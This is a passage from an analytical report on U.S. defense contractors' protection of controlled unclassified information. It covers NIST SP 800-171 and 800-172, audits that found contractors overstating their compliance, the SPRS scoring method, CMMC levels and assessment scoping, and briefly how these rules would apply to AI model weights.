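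DoD still holds contractors to Revision 2. The clause normally requires whichever version is in effect when DoD asks for bids, so publishing Revision 3 would have immediately changed the terms of new contracts. DoD prevented this with a class deviation, a department-wide departure from the published procurement rules. The deviation substitutes Revision 2 for the version in effect, according to ND-ISAC's *Class Deviation—Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting*. ComplianceForge, a vendor of compliance documents, dates the deviation to May 2024, the same month as Revision 3. CMMC is probably another reason for DoD to wait, because the program scores companies against the 110 requirements and a switch would mean redoing the scoring.

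The wider overhaul of procurement rules has since changed some clause numbers. DoD adopted its revised rules through class deviations that took effect on February 1, 2026, with formal rulemaking to follow, according to *DFARS Overhaul Class Deviations* (2026). The main clause is still 252.204-7012, but its text now names Revision 2, and the instructions for using it have moved to DFARS part 240. The clause on DoD's assessments of contractors is now 252.240-7997. The FAR clause with the 15 basic requirements for federal contract information has changed from 52.204-21 to 52.240-93, according to JD Supra's *DoD Reorganizes Cybersecurity Clauses in Follow up to FAR 'Overhaul'*. DoD suspended the next phase of CMMC in July 2026 but kept the requirement to comply with Revision 2.

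The overhaul left some old text in place. The clause still requires contractors to implement the standard by December 31, 2017. Under the companion notice, bidders still promise to meet the version in effect when DoD asks for bids, unless the contracting officer authorizes something else. Read literally, the notice requires Revision 3, while the clause in the resulting contract specifies Revision 2.

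## Audits find that contractors overstated their security, 2018 to 2021 and since

In 2017, DoD relied on its contractors' promises to implement NIST SP 800-171. It could in principle use contract remedies against a company that broke its promise, but it told companies at a meeting in June that it would not inspect their systems. According to a September memorandum, the contract clause did not require the government to monitor them. Both statements appear in the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information* (2019), which tested whether contractors had kept their promises.

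The arrangement was cheap, and contractors had reasons to keep their word. They had their own designs to protect, and breaking a promise could lose a company its biggest customer. But a promise enforced only by liability works best when the customer can tell that it has been broken, and DoD often could not.

### The theft of Navy undersea warfare data

In January and February 2018, hackers working for China's Ministry of State Security broke into a Navy contractor's computers, according to investigators cited in a Washington Post story that SecurityWeek relayed. The contractor, which the Post did not name, worked for the Naval Undersea Warfare Center in Rhode Island. The hackers took 614 gigabytes, more than nine times the volume in the Su Bin case. The files covered submarine sensors, cryptographic systems and a project called Sea Dragon. According to Defense News' *Chinese hackers steal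 sensitive Navy program data* (2018), Sea Dragon was meant to produce a supersonic anti-ship missile for submarines, and the contractor kept the data on an unclassified network.

The theft became public on June 8, 2018, and the Secretary of Defense asked the inspector general that day to audit contractors' protection of CUI. In October, after several data losses, the Secretary of the Navy ordered a separate review, which he released on March 12, 2019 (U.S. Navy, *Secretary of the Navy Releases Cybersecurity Readiness Review*, 2019).

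*Cybersecurity Readiness Review* (Bayer, O'Connor and colleagues, 2019) said that the Navy had relied on suppliers to report their own vulnerabilities and breaches, and that this system "has demonstrably failed". The reviewers thought the Navy knew of only a small share of these incidents and fully investigated even fewer. In a passage quoted by Federal News Network, they also concluded that "the timelines have not been enforced" for contractors' security.

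Bayer and colleagues described contractors as no less motivated than people in uniform to protect what was theirs, and blamed the Navy for not adequately warning them about the threat. They drew on 85 interviews and 31 site visits, and did not investigate the individual thefts. The review is therefore good evidence of what senior people believed had gone wrong, but it cannot show how many contractors had met the standard. The Navy had meanwhile started to audit some of its contractors, according to a statement in *Senate Hearing 116-260*.

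### What auditors found at nine contractors

The inspector general's staff began with a list of 12,075 contractors that held DoD contracts worth at least $1 million. They asked DoD's contracting offices which contracts involved CUI on the contractor's own systems, put those contracts in random order, and took the first contractor listed under each part of DoD. This gave them 26 contractors, although an appendix gives the number as 24.

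Seventeen of the 26 then dropped out because their contracts had expired or involved no CUI, or because they kept the CUI on government equipment. DoD had no reliable record of which companies held its information, so it could not have checked them all.

The auditors added one company from an earlier audit, which brought the total to ten. One of the ten used government equipment, so the auditors looked only at how it had handled a leak of classified information. They tested security controls at the other nine and found weaknesses in all nine.

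| Weakness | Contractors, out of nine |
|---|---:|
| Slow automatic locking, or no effective limit on failed logins | 8 |
| Multifactor authentication not enforced | 7 |
| Passwords too weak | 7 |
| Known vulnerabilities not fixed in time | 6 |
| CUI on removable media not protected | 6 |
| Activity records not produced or reviewed | 3 |
| Access not matched to users' duties | 3 |
| No scans for vulnerabilities | 2 |
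| Poor physical security | 2 |
| Security incidents not tracked | 1 |
| No supervision of an outside security provider | 1 |

All nine contractors had gaps in multifactor authentication when the auditors arrived, but the count excludes two that closed theirs during the audit. At one of the others, a small business, the system administrator thought the measure was a financial hardship for firms of its size. Another let employees inside its building log in without a second factor because it trusted its physical security.

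Some contractors' failure to fix known vulnerabilities is harder to excuse. At one company, a scan in July 2018 found 638 known flaws, and 432 of them remained in September. The company's scanning software rated 37 of these critical and 333 high. At another, auditors found an unpatched flaw for which the software's maker had released a fix in 2011. Several companies had no plan of action for the flaws they left open, and one official said there were too many to track.

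During an earlier audit, in May 2017, the inspector general's staff found that one of the nine companies was protecting its network with passwords alone. When they returned in November 2018, the company still had not finished introducing multifactor authentication, because its staff had to set up each of 200 workstations by hand. It recorded user activity on only 18 of its more than 200 devices. An official at its customer, the Missile Defense Agency, nevertheless believed that the company fully complied, because its security plan explained how it would address the weaknesses.

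Other customers were no more demanding. The Army Corps of Engineers' representative for one contract did not know the DFARS clause and saw no need to ask for the company's security plan. A Navy lawyer thought a contractor's self-certification was sufficient oversight and doubted that the Navy had the right to check. In November 2018, DoD issued guidance that encouraged its offices to review plans and visit contractors but did not require either.

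### How much the audits prove

The inspector general's staff called their sample "nonstatistical", so it can't provide an estimate of the failure rate among all 12,075 contractors. But they did not pick the companies on suspicion, and eight of the nine appear to have come from the spreadsheet draw. If half of all contractors with CUI had met the standard in full, the chance that eight picked at random would all fall short would be 1 in 256. If a quarter had met it, the chance would be about 1 in 10.

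These odds are only a rough guide, because the sampling gave each part of DoD equal weight and favored companies with many contracts. Favoring those companies probably did not make the results look worse, since they can usually afford better security. The audit is strong evidence that full compliance was not the norm in 2018, but it does not rule out that a substantial minority of contractors fully complied.

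Some of the failures were not clear breaches, because NIST SP 800-171 sets no minimum password length and does not specify how quickly an idle computer must lock. The auditors preferred DoD's internal settings of 15 characters and 15 minutes. They accepted that these did not yet bind contractors and recommended that DoD impose them. DoD's chief information officer replied that the CUI rule prohibited this, and the auditors disagreed. The table's two rows on locking and passwords should therefore be given less weight, although one company did allow unlimited login attempts.

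Other failures concerned paperwork. A company that reported its incidents to DoD without keeping a formal log of them had a weaker process, but was not necessarily easier to hack. The same may be true of a company whose staff requested access by e-mail instead of on a form. The auditors described how attackers could exploit the weaknesses they found, but did not report any resulting thefts.

But at least six of the nine companies failed on each of three protections: requiring a second factor at login, patching flaws, and encrypting memory sticks. At those companies, these failures mattered more than the missing documents, because they made it easier for an attacker to use a stolen password or exploit a flaw, and let anyone who found a memory stick read it. A lenient auditor might have listed fewer faults, but would still have found serious ones at most of the companies.

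The same faults appeared elsewhere. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Common Cybersecurity Weaknesses Related to the Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information* (2023) brought together five audits from 2018 to 2023, which covered 29 contractors. Four of the five found poor authentication, four found vulnerabilities that companies had not identified or had not fixed in time, and four found unprotected CUI on removable media. One of the five, from 2020, concerned DoD's artificial intelligence data and technology. It covered only two contractors but produced 14 recommendations on security weaknesses.

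The 2023 summary also covers five contractors that the Justice Department was investigating for possible fraud. All five had failed to identify or fix vulnerabilities in time, and four did not scan for malicious software. These cases are weak evidence about ordinary contractors, because investigators already suspected the companies.

DoD was slow to act on the audits. By October 2023, 24 of their 116 recommendations were still open, including seven from the 2019 audit that were more than four years old. Those seven included recommendations to assess contractors before awarding contracts and to take action against those that failed. DoD officials had told the auditors in 2019 that DoD offices could already penalize contractors for noncompliance. However, DoD had no routine way of knowing which contractors were not complying.

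### A score from −203 to 110

In February 2019, before the inspector general published the audit, DoD's under secretary for acquisition concluded that checking compliance contract by contract was inefficient. If a company had fifty contracts and one network, fifty contracting officers could each ask about that network. She told the Defense Contract Management Agency, which administers many of DoD's contracts, to propose a way to assess companies as a whole.

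The agency began a pilot in June 2019. Its team of assessors became the Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Assessment Center (DIBCAC). On November 7, DoD released the first version of a common scoring method, according to a presentation by DIBCAC (2020). An interim rule took effect on November 30, 2020. It required bidders that had to follow NIST SP 800-171 to have a score under this method in the Supplier Performance Risk System (SPRS), a DoD database, and required contracting officers to check for the score, as the Aerospace Corporation's *Supplier Performance Risk System* (2021) explains.

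Every company starts with 110 points and loses points for each requirement it has not met, according to *SPRS and Meeting CMMC Requirements with Self-Assessment*, a guide from the compliance firm Lazarus Alliance. DoD deducts more for requirements it considers more important: up to five points for each of 44 requirements, three for each of 14 and one for each of 51. The remaining requirement, a system security plan, has no point value because an assessor cannot score a company without one. A company that had a plan but met none of the other requirements would lose 313 points (220 + 42 + 51) and score −203.

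For most requirements there is no partial credit. The exceptions are multifactor authentication and validated encryption, which cost five points if they are missing altogether and three if the company has done part of the work. The machine shop that makes the aircraft bracket might score itself like this:

| Requirement | What the shop has done | Points lost |
|---|---|---:|
| 3.3.1 Keep audit logs | Turned off logging on its file server | 5 |
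| 3.11.2 Scan for vulnerabilities | Never scanned | 5 |
| 3.1.5 Least privilege | Let every user open every folder | 3 |
| 3.5.3 Multifactor authentication | Covered administrators and remote users only | 3 |
| 3.13.11 Validated encryption | Encrypted the drawing with an untested product | 3 |
| 3.1.8 Limit failed logins | Set no limit | 1 |

If the shop meets everything else, it loses 20 points and scores 90. But suppose it also has a written policy against personal memory sticks, while its computers accept any stick. Under requirement 3.8.7, companies must control the use of removable media, and they lose five points if they don't. If the owner decides the policy is enough, the score stays at 90, but an assessor who wants the computers to block unapproved sticks would score the shop at 85.

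A similar disagreement arose in the 2019 audit when the auditors faulted a contractor's handling of removable media and its customer, U.S. Transportation Command, objected. The command cited DoD guidance that a policy, a process and monitoring for compliance would address requirement 3.8.7. The auditors eventually accepted that the company's scanning of memory sticks met the purpose of their recommendation, provided the command sent proof. DoD's own offices disagreed about this requirement, so a shop owner could easily choose the favorable reading in good faith.

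If the owner also counts multifactor authentication as done because the shop uses it, and encryption as done because the drawing is encrypted, the score rises to 96. Three favorable judgments raise the score from 85 to 96 with no change to the shop's computers. Mistakes of this kind cannot plausibly explain the largest gaps. The contractor MORSECORP, for example, reported a score of 104 before a consultant scored it at −142.

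PubKGroup, a publisher for government contractors, reported that DoD set no minimum passing score. A self-assessment could be up to three years old, according to a federal *NIST Requirement Notice* for grant recipients. A contracting officer checking the database could therefore accept a score of 20 or 104 without knowing whether it was accurate. But an honest low score was a written admission that the company had not met the clause, so a company that assessed itself carefully could look worse than one that did not.

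DoD called these self-assessments "basic" and had its own staff conduct two stronger kinds. Government staff review the company's documents in a "medium" assessment, and in a "high" assessment they also check whether the measures are in place. DIBCAC could not visit every contractor. A Defense Contract Management Agency official had told the inspector general's staff that the agency lacked the resources to review all the contractors it oversaw, so it would choose among them by risk.

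The best test of self-scoring would compare the score each company filed with the score DIBCAC later gave it. HCRS, which sells compliance services, repeated a claim from another vendor, FutureFeed, that audits had found errors at 75 percent of contractors that claimed to meet all DoD requirements. Even if the figure is right, it does not measure how far companies overstated their scores, because a company that missed one requirement would count the same as one that missed fifty.

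### Surveys up to 2026

Industry surveys cover more companies than the audits, but they rely on contractors' own accounts, and the firms that pay for them often sell fixes for the problems reported. In a 2026 survey of 302 defense contractors, the average SPRS score was 51, up from 33 a year earlier, according to MeriTalk (2026), a government technology news site. But only 65 percent of those that had filed a score were very or extremely confident that it was accurate, down from 89 percent in 2025 and 94 percent in 2024.

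The survey is probably the one that CyberSheath, which prepares contractors for CMMC, released in August 2026. *Contractors’ CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind* (Kovacs, 2026) covers it together with a survey that Kiteworks, which sells software for exchanging sensitive files, published the same week. The rising confidence in the title need not conflict with the fall to 65 percent, because a company can feel surer that it will pass an assessment while doubting the score it filed earlier.

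Scores may have risen because security improved, or because companies learned to claim more. The fall in confidence does not show which, but it may be a good sign, because contractors were preparing for outside assessments until the suspension in July. Some had probably checked their scores against the evidence an assessor would want and found that evidence weak.

CyberSheath's chief executive, Emil Sayegh, told Heckmann (2026), in *Consultants Warn of Overconfidence as CMMC Phase 2 Deadline Looms*, that when a company's own technology staff work out its score, "it is always overstated". For example, he said, some companies claim to use multifactor authentication but have not extended it to every system that handles CUI. Sayegh's company profits when contractors doubt themselves, and he mostly meets those that have decided they need help, so "always" is too strong. But his example matches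 what the inspector general's staff, who had no commercial interest, found in 2018.

Perry Keating of Protiviti, another consulting firm, told Heckmann that a company's practices can differ from its documents. A company may write that it uses 16-character passwords while its employees use shorter ones, and a self-assessment based on the documents would miss the difference. The paperwork failures in the 2019 audit were the reverse, since a company might have had better protection than its records showed.

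Contractors seem to see some value in an outside check. In a summer 2026 survey by Redspin, three quarters of respondents saw benefits in certification beyond eligibility for contracts, and 68.8 percent of that group named independent validation as one of them. Redspin employs certified CMMC assessors, so it has an interest in that answer. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* did not report how many companies took part.

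The average score of 51 is better evidence than any of the opinions. The respondents may not represent the whole industry, but contractors have little reason to score themselves too low. The average company in the survey scored itself 59 points short of full compliance with a standard that DoD had told contractors to implement by the end of 2017.

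## Stricter requirements against state attackers, 2019 to 2021 and since

A contractor that actually meets all 110 requirements in SP 800-171 may still be unable to defend itself against a foreign intelligence service. *Enhanced Security Requirements for Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information*, or NIST SP 800-172 (Ross, Pillitteri and colleagues, 2021), states that those requirements "are not designed to address the APT", or advanced persistent threat. It adds 35 requirements for contractors that an APT is likely to attack.

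These attackers change methods when one fails, and they combine hacking with deception and physical access. Ross and colleagues accepted that such a group may get in despite a company's best defenses, in which case the company has to find the intruders, limit what they can reach and remove them. SP 800-171 covers some of this by requiring logs and an ability to respond to incidents, but it does not require companies to search for intruders who have evaded detection.

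NIST first circulated the stricter requirements in 2019 as a draft supplement called SP 800-171B. NIST released the next draft, *Enhanced Security Requirements for Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information* (2020), on July 6 under the document's present number. The public had until August 21 to comment, according to JD Supra, and NIST issued the final version in February 2021.

Like the original 110, the extra requirements bind a company only through a contract or other agreement. NIST meant them for CUI connected with a "critical program" or "high value asset", and left each agency to decide which programs and assets qualify. An agency can therefore treat information in the same CUI category differently. For example, if drawings of two aircraft brackets were both Controlled Technical Information, DoD could treat only one drawing as critical because its bracket is for a new bomber. The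 company can again confine the measures to a separate zone of its network.

### Three aims

Ross and colleagues sorted the 35 requirements by three aims, with four requirements serving two aims each. Nineteen serve the first aim, an architecture that resists penetration, with few ways in and barriers that stop an intruder from moving around. Thirteen serve the second, operations that limit the damage, which mostly means having skilled people who can detect intruders and respond. Seven serve the third, which NIST calls cyber resiliency and survivability. This means that systems should keep working during an attack, recover afterwards, and be hard for an attacker to predict.

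Unlike SP 800-171, the standard is also meant to prevent attackers from altering information or making it unavailable, so it is relevant to tampering with model weights as well as stealing them.

Ross and colleagues did not expect agencies to impose all 35 requirements. They advised agencies to balance their selection across the three aims, because a company that put all its effort into one could be badly exposed on the other two.

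### What the requirements involve

Under requirement 3.1.1e, dual authorization, two authorized people must approve a critical or sensitive operation. For example, an administrator at a company that designs submarine sensors could not delete the backups or change the security software alone. Ross and colleagues present this mainly as protection against insiders, and suggest rotating the people who share the duty to make it harder for two of them to conspire. Dual authorization should also hinder an outsider who has stolen one administrator's password. A company can enforce the rule through software or a written procedure, but a written procedure will not stop someone who ignores it.

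Requirement 3.6.1e calls for a security operations center, a team that monitors the company's systems and investigates and responds to suspicious events. NIST left the operating hours blank for each agency to fill in. DoD chose 24 hours a day, seven days a week, "with allowance for remote/on-call staff", according to the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR). The person responsible overnight may therefore be asleep at home. A small company can hire an outside firm to do the work. DoD also requires a response team that the company can deploy within 24 hours.

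Threat hunting, requirement 3.11.2e, is meant to find intruders whom existing defenses have missed. Hunters assume that someone may already be inside and search for traces, such as unusual network traffic, unexpected changes to files, or malicious code. The sensor company's hunters might notice that an engineer's computer contacts the same unfamiliar address every night. The company would then have 72 hours to report the incident. But DoD requires hunts on an "on-going aperiodic basis or when indications warrant", which sets no minimum frequency or effort.

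Isolation, requirement 3.13.4e, can vary greatly in strength. The weakest form uses software to divide one physical network into several virtual ones. A stronger form lets engineers view sensitive files through a remote desktop that blocks file transfers unless two people approve. The strongest keeps the files on dedicated machines with no connection to other networks. DoD accepts physical isolation, logical isolation (separation by software), or both, so a company could meet the requirement with virtual networks alone. An attacker who found a flaw in the separating software might then cross from one virtual network to another.

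Requirement 3.14.1e deals with tampered software. A software maker can sign a program cryptographically, and the customer's computer can check the signature before running the program. The check fails if anyone has altered the program since the maker signed it. The alternative is a root of trust, a component the computer relies on to verify other software, starting with the code that runs at startup. Ross and colleagues consider roots of trust in hardware more secure. Neither method helps if the attacker got into the software maker's systems and inserted malicious code before the maker signed the program.

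Requirement 3.12.1e is penetration testing, in which specialists try to break in. Automated scanners look for known flaws, but a human tester can combine several minor flaws into a route to the sensitive files. DoD requires a test at least once a year or when the company makes significant security changes.

Two of the more unusual requirements assume that the attacker may already have broken in. Under one of them, 3.14.4e, the company regularly rebuilds selected systems from a trusted copy. This can remove undetected malicious code and may force an attacker who spent months getting in to start again. The trusted copy has to be clean, and rebuilding too often can make systems unstable.

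Under 3.13.3e, the company misleads attackers. It might set up a decoy network where it can study their methods, or plant files that reveal when someone has taken them. It could also mix false designs with real ones, so that thieves can't trust what they steal. False designs could mislead the company's own engineers too, so Ross and colleagues want the company to coordinate any disinformation with the agency and plan how to keep legitimate users from relying on it.

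### The 24 requirements DoD chose

DoD picked 24 of the 35 enhanced requirements for CMMC Level 3, the highest level of its certification program. They apply in addition to the 110 requirements of SP 800-171, and DoD's own assessors are to check them. The table groups all 35 by SP 800-171 family and omits the four families that have no enhanced requirements.

| Family | Chosen for Level 3 | Left out |
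|---|---|---|
| Access control | Only equipment the company owns or issues; controlled transfers between security zones | Dual authorization |
| Awareness and training | Training on advanced threats; practical exercises | None |
| Configuration management | Trusted record of approved components; automatic detection of faulty or unauthorized ones; automated inventory | None |
| Identification and authentication | Two-way cryptographic checks between devices; no connection for unknown or badly configured devices | Automated password management |
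| Incident response | Security operations center; response team | None |
| Personnel security | Protection of systems when adverse information emerges about a person | Enhanced screening and periodic reassessment |
| Risk assessment | Threat intelligence; threat hunting; advanced analytics; documented security choices; reviews of effectiveness; monitoring of supply-chain risk; supply-chain plan | None |
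| Security assessment | Penetration testing | None |
| System and communications protection | Isolation | Varied components; unpredictable changes; deception; moving or splitting up functions and data |
| System and information integrity | Software integrity checks; coverage or separation of specialized equipment; use of outside threat indicators | Monitoring for suspicious behavior; rebuilding from a trusted copy; removal of unneeded CUI; verification that critical components work correctly |

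The 11 omissions include dual authorization and enhanced screening, which are probably the two most useful requirements against an employee who secretly works for a foreign government. For screening, Level 3 companies have only the loosely worded requirement in SP 800-171. They must also protect their systems if adverse information comes to light about someone with access to CUI, for example by restricting that person's access, but a recruited employee with a clean record would not trigger this requirement.

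The selection is also uneven across NIST's three aims. DoD kept 14 of the 19 requirements that serve penetration resistance and 11 of the 13 that serve damage limitation, but only two of the seven that serve resilience. Those two, isolation and the trusted record of approved components, also serve penetration resistance. DoD dropped all five requirements that serve resilience alone, which is hard to reconcile with NIST's advice to balance the three aims.

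The section of the regulation that lists the 24 requirements does not explain the choice. NIST's comments suggest that some of the omitted requirements would have been expensive or impractical. Ross and colleagues warned that small organizations might struggle to use varied components, and that moving functions from place to place makes more work for defenders as well as attackers. They noted that formal verification, mathematically proving that software has a given property, takes so long that makers of commercial operating systems do not use it.

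Cost does not explain some of the others well. A company can introduce dual authorization through a procedure, and deleting old CUI mostly takes discipline. DoD may have thought that existing requirements overlapped enough with them. That is plausible for monitoring, since Level 3 companies must monitor their network boundaries under SP 800-171 and also run a security operations center. It is less plausible for dual authorization, which has no close substitute among the 110 requirements in SP 800-171 or the 24 added for Level 3.

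DoD has little experience of applying the 24 requirements. GAO describes Level 3 as a condition of "select contracts", which program managers choose. DoD planned to phase in Level 3 reviews from November 2027, but in July 2026 it suspended the program's future milestones, according to *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, an analysis by the think tank CSIS. A company that wanted to prepare early would first need a Level 2 certificate from an outside assessor. Few companies, if any, are therefore likely to have completed a Level 3 assessment.

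The Department of Defense's final rule, *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024), reports that DIBCAC had assessed 357 companies by October 2024, including the major prime contractors. These were not Level 3 assessments; they measured compliance with the 110 requirements of SP 800-171.

### Revision 3

NIST has since replaced the 2021 standard. It published a first draft of the new version, *Enhanced Security Requirements for Protecting CUI* (NIST, 2024), in November 2024 and the final text, *Enhanced Security Requirements for Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information* (Pillitteri and Ross, 2026), on May 13, 2026. NIST skipped Revisions 1 and 2 and called the final text Revision 3 to match Revision 3 of SP 800-171, which it supplements.

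NIST says the new version expands the requirements on access control, network segmentation, equipment tracking, and supply-chain security. It also follows the structure of the revised SP 800-171 and comes with new procedures for assessors. Agencies still choose which requirements to impose, and Pillitteri and Ross do not expect them to choose every one.

Revision 3 does not change what DoD requires at Level 3, because the regulation in the eCFR specifies the February 2021 edition. CSIS describes Level 3 as drawing on the new revision, but the text does not support that. The law firm Wiley, in *Contractors Should Prepare as NIST Finalizes Enhanced Security Requirements* (2026), advised contractors to plan for the new requirements before DoD adopts them.

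DoD would have trouble adopting Revision 3 of the supplement alone, because NIST wrote it to accompany Revision 3 of SP 800-171 and DoD still enforces Revision 2. A company at Level 3 would have to combine two standards with different structures, and DoD would have to check for gaps and overlaps between them. DoD would also have to choose again which requirements to impose, and could reconsider dual authorization when it did.

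### Whether the requirements stop state attackers

For most of its requirements, SP 800-172 lists the effects they should have on an attacker, such as delaying, containing or exposing an intrusion. NIST does not claim that the requirements stop state attackers. Ross and colleagues drew them from NIST's existing catalogue of controls and developed them with known methods of attack in mind. There is a sensible argument for each requirement, but that argument does not show that the requirement has worked in practice.

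The examples in the standard are hypothetical. In one, a defender restores important software from a clean copy at random intervals, which deletes malicious code. Ross and colleagues do not report how often this defeats real intruders or how quickly the intruders return. They say risk "cannot be eliminated" and that readers should not assume any effect is complete, even one with a name like "negate".

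The standard lists no direct effect on an attacker for two of its 35 requirements, which are to use advanced automation to help analysts and to record the reasons for security decisions. Both may help indirectly. DoD chose both for Level 3 but left out deception, for which the standard lists more kinds of effect than for almost any other requirement. The number of effects is a crude guide to a requirement's value, but it suggests that the number of requirements DoD chose, 24 of 35, is a poor measure of how much protection a company gets.

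Past thefts from defense contractors do not answer the question either. State hackers got into contractors' networks, but audits found that many contractors had not met the basic 110 requirements. If a company left known flaws open for months, we cannot tell from its losses whether meeting all 110 would have kept the hackers out, let alone whether another 24 would have.

A future comparison of incident reports from Level 3 companies and other companies could mislead. Level 3 companies would hold the information that foreign states most want, so they would probably face more attacks. They would also have threat hunters and a security operations center to detect intrusions that other companies miss. They might therefore report more incidents even if the requirements worked well.

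Penetration tests could provide better evidence. DoD could send the same skilled team against companies with and without the enhanced measures, and record how far the testers got and how long they went unnoticed. Level 3 already calls for yearly tests, and Ross and colleagues want the testers to use the methods that a company's likely attackers would use. But a company that chooses and pays its own testers has some reason to prefer an easy test. A state can also spend years on one target, recruit an employee or compromise a supplier, which a test lasting a few weeks can hardly reproduce. A state could therefore very probably get in wherever the testers did, but the testers' failure is only modest evidence that a state would fail too.

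## How certification was designed, cut back and made law, 2019 to 2025

In 2019, DoD announced a program that would require companies to earn a security certificate before they could win a contract, instead of vouching for their own security. That December, Congress ordered DoD to develop a "consistent, comprehensive framework" for contractors' cybersecurity by February 1, 2020. The law listed certification by outside organizations as one possible element, according to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Audit of the DoD’s Process for Authorizing Third‑Party Organizations* (2025).

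### Five levels, then three

DoD set out the first version of CMMC in September 2020, in the same interim rule that made contractors file compliance scores. That version had five levels, and an outside organization had to assess companies at every level. Assessors would look at a company's practices, such as how it controlled logins, and at its processes, meaning how firmly it had built those practices into its routine (the "maturity" in the program's name).

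This responded directly to the audits, because no company could assess its own compliance. But even a company whose most sensitive information was a delivery schedule would have had to pay for an assessment. DoD received about 750 public comments on the rule. According to GAO, contractors objected to the program's complexity and especially to the cost of outside assessments. Many objections came from small businesses, which make up roughly three-quarters of the defense industrial base. Commenters also wanted DoD to align the program with existing federal standards.

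DoD began an internal review in March 2021 and announced CMMC 2.0 on November 4. *Cyber Developments* (2021), an alert from the law firm Wiley, called the original concept "radically altered". DoD suspended the first version, and the new one would not be binding until DoD wrote it into regulations (Hogan Lovells, *U.S. Department of Defense launches CMMC 2.0*, 2021).

The new version had three levels. Level 1 needed only a self-assessment. Level 2 consisted of the 110 requirements of SP 800-171, which companies with CUI already had to meet, so it added a check but no new security measures. The Department of Defense's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) 2.0 Updates and Way Forward* (2021) split Level 2 in two, in a passage that GovForum reproduces. "Prioritized acquisitions" would require an outside assessment, and the rest would require a self-assessment every year. The final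 regulation loosened this further, requiring the Level 2 self-assessment only every three years.

Dropping outside assessments at the lowest level made sense, because a thief gains little from most federal contract information. Self-assessment for CUI is harder to defend, because DoD's own auditors had shown that contractors with CUI often fell short of what they had promised. DoD would now rely on some of these companies to report on their own compliance again, though with a deadline for fixing gaps.

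### Two rules

DoD needed two regulations to put the program into effect. The program rule, part 170 of title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations, defines the levels and the assessment procedure. DoD proposed it in December 2023 and published the final text on October 15, 2024, effective December 16. No company could lose a contract under this rule alone, because contracting officers follow the procurement rules in title 48.

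Because of the split, the first phase had to wait for the procurement rule, an amendment to the DFARS that DoD published on September 10, 2025. The rule took effect on November 10, about six years after DoD had announced the program. The split confused at least one law firm, Faegre Drinker (2024), which told clients that the first phase would begin on December 16, 2024.

Once a solicitation includes a CMMC requirement, the contracting officer may not award the contract to a company without the required status. The Department of Defense (DoD) explained when it published the program rule that the officer also may not extend an existing contract with such a company or exercise an option in it. The status belongs to a particular computer system, not the whole company. According to the Federal Register (2025), each assessment therefore gets a ten-character identifier in DoD's supplier database,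 and a status counts as "current" only if the company's compliance has not changed since the assessment.

The CMMC requirement does not apply to very small purchases or to purchases of only commercial off-the-shelf items. Senior acquisition officials can also waive it. A company with a waiver must still protect the information but does not have to show through CMMC that it does so.

### What each level requires

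The Department of Defense's regulation creates four possible statuses, because Level 2 can be either self-assessed or assessed by a private outside firm. These firms are called CMMC third-party assessment organizations, or C3PAOs.

| Status | Information covered | Requirements | Assessor | How often |
|---|---|---:|---|---|
| Level 1 (Self) | FCI | 15 | The company | Every year |
| Level 2 (Self) | CUI | 110 | The company | Every three years |
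| Level 2 (C3PAO) | CUI for which DoD wants an outside check | 110 | A C3PAO | Every three years |
| Level 3 (DIBCAC) | CUI in the most critical programs | 110 + 24 | A C3PAO for the 110, then DIBCAC for the 24 | Every three years |

Since the suspension of July 2026, DoD requires only the two self-assessed statuses, according to the Department of War.

At every level, a senior official responsible for the company's compliance must affirm after each assessment, and again every year, that the company has met the requirements and will keep meeting them. If a company at Level 2 or 3 misses the yearly affirmation, its status lapses. At Level 3, the official must affirm compliance with both Level 2 and Level 3 each year, because different assessors checked the 110 requirements and the added 24. The affirmation attaches a named executive to the claim but gives DoD no new evidence about the company's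 computers. In the years between assessments, it is the only thing DoD regularly asks for.

DoD program managers choose the status for each contract, based on factors such as how critical the program is and how much damage a theft could do. Subcontractors generally need a status that matches the information they receive, but on a Level 3 contract, the minimum for a subcontractor with CUI is an outside Level 2 assessment. Suppose the manufacturer held Level 3 status for a new bomber's brackets and sent the drawing to the machine shop. Unless DoD asked for more, the shop could hold the same drawing without meeting any of the 24 requirements that Level 3 adds, such as threat hunting and a security operations center. A foreign intelligence service would then have good reason to attack the shop instead of the manufacturer.

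### Deciding what the assessor examines

If DoD had required an outside assessment for the bracket contract, the shop would have had to specify which equipment was in scope before the C3PAO started. The regulation sorts equipment into five types by its contact with CUI.

| Type | Example at the shop | What the assessor does |
|---|---|---|
| CUI asset | The file server with the drawing on it | Checks all Level 2 requirements |
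| Security protection asset | The firewall | Checks the requirements relevant to its job |
| Contractor risk managed asset | The office manager's computer, which could open the drawing but which company policy bars from doing so | Reviews the security plan and makes a limited check if something looks doubtful |
| Specialized asset | The computer-guided cutter | Reviews the security plan only |
| Out-of-scope asset | The payroll computer, on a separate network | Nothing |

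Specialized assets are checked only lightly, which leaves a gap because the cutter needs the bracket's dimensions to do its work. At Level 3, which is stricter, DIBCAC checks such machines against the added requirements, though the company may place another device in front of a machine that cannot meet a requirement by itself. DIBCAC also treats computers like the office manager's as full CUI assets.

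An outside firm that manages the shop's computers is also in scope if it handles CUI or security data such as passwords and logs. A cloud provider that handles CUI must instead meet the FedRAMP requirements. The shop has to work out for itself which kind of provider it has. The Cyber AB, the nonprofit that authorizes C3PAOs, told DoD in *Reforming CMMC and Reducing Compliance Burden for the DIB* (2026) that shops get too little guidance on this.

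The shop can narrow the scope of its assessment by keeping all its CUI in a separate zone of its network, known as an enclave. A computer that employees use to view the drawing can stay out of scope if it works only as a remote screen, keyboard and mouse. The Cyber AB built an enclave when it had to meet the 110 requirements itself. It used a version of Microsoft's cloud for government work that it called "extremely expensive".

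An enclave gives the company fewer machines to defend, but the certificate covers only the enclave. If an employee e-mailed the drawing from the enclave to an ordinary office computer, the drawing would be on a machine that no assessor had examined.

If model weights counted as CUI, an AI lab's enclave would have to include every server that ran the model for customers, including servers in rented data centers. Under the regulation, a machine stores CUI even if the information is only in its memory, so each of these servers would be a CUI asset. Researchers' laptops could stay out of scope only if the lab prevented them from receiving anything but the screen image.

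### From evidence to certificate

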